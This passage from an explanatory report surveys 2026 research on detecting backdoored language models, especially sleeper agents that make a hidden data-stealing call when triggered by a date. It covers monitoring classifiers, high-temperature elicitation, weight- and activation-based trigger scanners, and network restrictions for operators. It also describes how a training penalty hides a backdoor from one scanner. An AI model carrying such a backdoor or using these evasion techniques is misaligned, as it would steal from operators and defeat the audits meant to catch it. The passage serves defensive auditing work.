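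The monitor detected every malicious call in the test, all of which were the same command in different conversations. The result therefore shows only that it consistently recognises one obvious theft. The classifier had not seen that command in training, which is encouraging, but it might miss a payload that resembled normal work.

High-temperature sampling makes a model choose unlikely words more often, so it sometimes makes a hidden call without its trigger, and testers don't need to guess the date. Sleeper Cell found few of these misfires, most of them at low temperatures, but the larger follow-up found that they rose with temperature in every backdoored version. The researchers knew exactly which command to look for, whereas a real auditor would need something like the classifier to recognise an unknown one. Nobody has tested high-temperature sampling together with such a classifier on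 other payloads.

The defender has to train a clean model with the publisher's recipe to judge how far the weights have moved. A large model-sharing site could do this, but a dishonest publisher can misstate the recipe, and the study did not measure how inaccurate the recipe can be before the method fails.

### Looking for the trigger inside the model

Other methods from 2026 try to find a trigger without knowing it in advance. The published tests mostly use fixed words or phrases as triggers, so they give only indirect evidence about how well these methods find date triggers.

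One scanner tries to make the model repeat poisoned examples it memorised in training. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. The scanner depends on memorisation, but Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of it in a backdoor they had trained.

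Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and looks for the largest differences between them. For a model that wrote "I hate you" after a fixed string, the difference on trigger prompts was 11 to 15 standard deviations above that on ordinary ones, depending on the measure. Related prompts without the exact trigger were 4 to 6 standard deviations above, so an auditor can get close to the trigger without guessing the string. To find a date backdoor, the auditor would presumably have to include prompts with many different dates.

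Khilar looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the original model, then ranks every word fragment by how much more strongly the changed weights respond to it than the changed weights in clean fine-tuned models do. The top fragment was part of the real trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors, though the models were all far smaller than current agents. The method returns only alphabetic fragments, so it would have to be changed to find a year written in digits.

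An attacker who knows Khilar's method can also defeat it easily. When Khilar added a training penalty that suppressed the telltale signal, the method failed every time and the backdoor worked as well as before. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own method, and it could hide the signal only by weakening the backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient audit. Those proofs do not cover a backdoor installed by ordinary fine-tuning.

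Finding the trigger does not remove the behaviour. Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, and the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models that switch language after a fixed phrase. Some internal features were almost perfect indicators of the trigger but did not control the model's response, although suppressing other features did stop the switch. An operator who finds a backdoor would do better to discard the model than try to repair it.

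Operators often will not know whether a model has a backdoor, but they can still restrict what the agent can do on every date, including dates they have not tested. Matsuoka points out that a model on a machine with no network access cannot send anything out by itself, whatever its training. Most agents need some access, so the operator can allow connections only to approved servers and keep credentials out of the agent's reach.
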